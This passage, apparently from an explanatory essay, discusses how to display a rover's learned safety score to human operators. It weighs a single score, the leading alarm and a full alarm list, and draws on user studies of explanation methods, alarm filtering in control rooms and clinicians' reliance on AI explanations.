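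However, the explanations didn't reliably help people predict the next move, and nobody's predictions improved with practice. On three of the moves, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Participants with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. This suggests that the rover's bars are more useful for reviewing a day's driving than for deciding within seconds whether to intervene.

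Newer results are not much more encouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
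|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. The forecast of rewards worked well for one goal, losing a life, because that was the only one with negative rewards. The forecast didn't split rewards by type, so this result is little evidence about reward bars. But the participants' misplaced confidence is a good reason to test a display by giving operators a fault to find rather than asking them whether the display is clear.

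### Checking a score that nobody wrote

A learned score may have no readable weights, but an engineer who can run it can measure how much each alarm counts in a logged state by raising the alarms by 0.01, one at a time. If the score rises by 0.002 for battery and 0.006 for damage, a unit of damage counts three times as much as a unit of battery in that state. This is close to the ratio of 2.5 given by the weights derived earlier from an engineer's trades. The ratio can differ in other states, so the engineer needs to repeat the test across the whole log.

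Other tests don't require agreement on how much one alarm counts against another. The score shouldn't drop when an alarm rises, and one alarm at 1 should trigger a response even if the others are at 0. If it doesn't, the score is eclipsing that alarm. Learned scores could easily fail these tests. If operators have always stopped the rover when its safety alarm reached 0.9, the log contains no cases of the rover falling at that level, and a score learned from that log may treat 0.9 as safe.

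Engineers can test an explanation method on a case where they already know the answer. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested a method that separates the values a group of people shares from those of each individual. It recovered the individual differences they had built into artificial data, but on two real datasets the individual part didn't reliably improve predictions. The rover's team could build a score that depends only on damage and check whether the method identifies damage as the cause. Passing would show that the method can find a cause, but not that its explanation of the real score is useful.

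A robot can also show where its learned score is weak. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm says which feature it is unsure about, such as how close it may come to a laptop, and asks a person to demonstrate.

### A score, a name or a list?

The table compares three displays for the drive across the boulder field.

| Display | At 8:00 | At 14:00 | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
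| Score alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | decide whether to look closer |
| Score and leading alarm | 0.30, battery | 0.30, damage | choose a remedy for one problem |
| Full list | 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | check whether the remedy is possible |

Naming the leading alarm would have exposed the damage by noon and would take up almost no space. But it can also mislead an operator. If the supplies alarm is at 0.8 and the battery alarm is at 0.75, the display names only supplies, and the operator may send the rover to a depot it doesn't have enough charge to reach. The designer also has to decide whether "leading" means the highest alarm or the one that adds most to the score. With weights of 0.16 for battery and 0.40 for damage, a battery alarm of 0.5 is higher than a damage alarm of 0.3 but adds less to the score (0.08 compared with 0.12).

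A score alone can still help an operator decide which robot in a fleet needs attention first, as Ramesh and colleagues suggest. An operator with 20 rovers would then compare 20 numbers instead of 80. But reading even one number takes attention. In the later test of a health bar, the eight operators also had to compare rotated shapes, and their accuracy on that task was 90% with the bar and 95% without it. One operator first mistook the bar for a timer, and another didn't know what to do when it turned amber.

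Ramesh and colleagues also showed these operators three versions of the bar with increasing detail. Four of the eight rated the simplest version best for knowing *when* to change how much control they took, while the most detailed version got the highest ratings for knowing *why*. These ratings fit the idea that a score is good for raising an alarm and a list is good for finding its cause, but they are weak evidence because Towers and colleagues found that ratings are a poor guide to performance.

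Better evidence on long lists comes from control rooms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw every alarm, and another had the less critical ones filtered out. Filtering made little difference in two scenarios with few alarms. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The filtered group made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the plant going longer, although the group that saw every alarm reportedly set the cooling more accurately.

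Filtering kept the names of the important alarms, so the experiment supports shortening the list of alarms but not merging them into one score. Four alarms are too few to be a flood, but a rover with a separate alarm for every motor, joint and heater could produce one. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites guidance from oil refineries that about 5% of alarms should have emergency priority, 15% high and 80% low. It also lists poor alarm prioritisation as one cause of an explosion at a Texaco refinery.

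Operators can avoid some of this trade-off by opening the details only when they need them. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted risk predictions to show a chart of each factor's contribution by default, with "what if" scenarios available on a click. But extra explanation can mislead. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and that explanations written by a language model raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. A list of readings carries less of this risk because it contains no argument for a conclusion. If the rover's display also offers a written diagnosis, the operator should look at the four readings and form a view before opening it.
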